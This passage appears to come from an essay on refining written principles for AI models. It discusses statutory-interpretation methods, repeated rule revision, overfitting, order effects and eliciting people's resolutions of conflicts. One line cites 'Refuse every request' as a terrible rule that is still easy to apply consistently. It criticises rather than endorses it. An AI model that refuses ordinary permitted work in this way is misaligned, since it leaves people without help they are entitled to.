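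*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) borrows two remedies for ambiguity from American law. One is to instruct a model to interpret rules in a particular way, much as judges follow conventions for reading statutes. The other is to rewrite the rules repeatedly so that models apply them more consistently, as a legislature or agency might. The paper reports initial promise for both. But developers need more than consistency, because a terrible rule, such as "Refuse every request", can also be easy to apply consistently.

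### What repeated revision would do

Findeis and colleagues extracted principles once and then tested them, as did Bell and colleagues. OpenAI described its consultation as a first iteration. *IterAlign* repeats its process, but its main result is about how harmless the models became. These results don't show whether principles would keep improving over many rounds, or how well the final principles would handle cases nobody had considered while revising them.

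More rounds could make a specification worse if developers keep every change that seems to improve the fit. Suppose a language model proposes 20 worthless changes. Each alters the verdict on five comparisons, and each new verdict is equally likely to move towards people's judgments or away from them. A change improves the fit if at least three of its five verdicts move towards people's judgments, which happens half the time, so about ten of the 20 will look like improvements. Testing those ten again on the original comparisons would remove none of them, but testing them on fresh comparisons would remove about five.

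The order of the cases might matter too, as it did for the philosophers who read about the switch and the push. OpenAI ran its automated procedure once with large batches of conversations and once with a single conversation at a time, and the two versions proposed many of the same changes, which is some indirect evidence about the effect of order. A more direct test would give a model the same counterexamples in several orders and compare the resulting principles.

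It would be harder to find out how the people who made the judgments would resolve a conflict between a principle and their own choices. Bell and colleagues asked people to rate principles, and OpenAI asked people to rank answers, but neither showed people such a conflict and asked them to resolve it.
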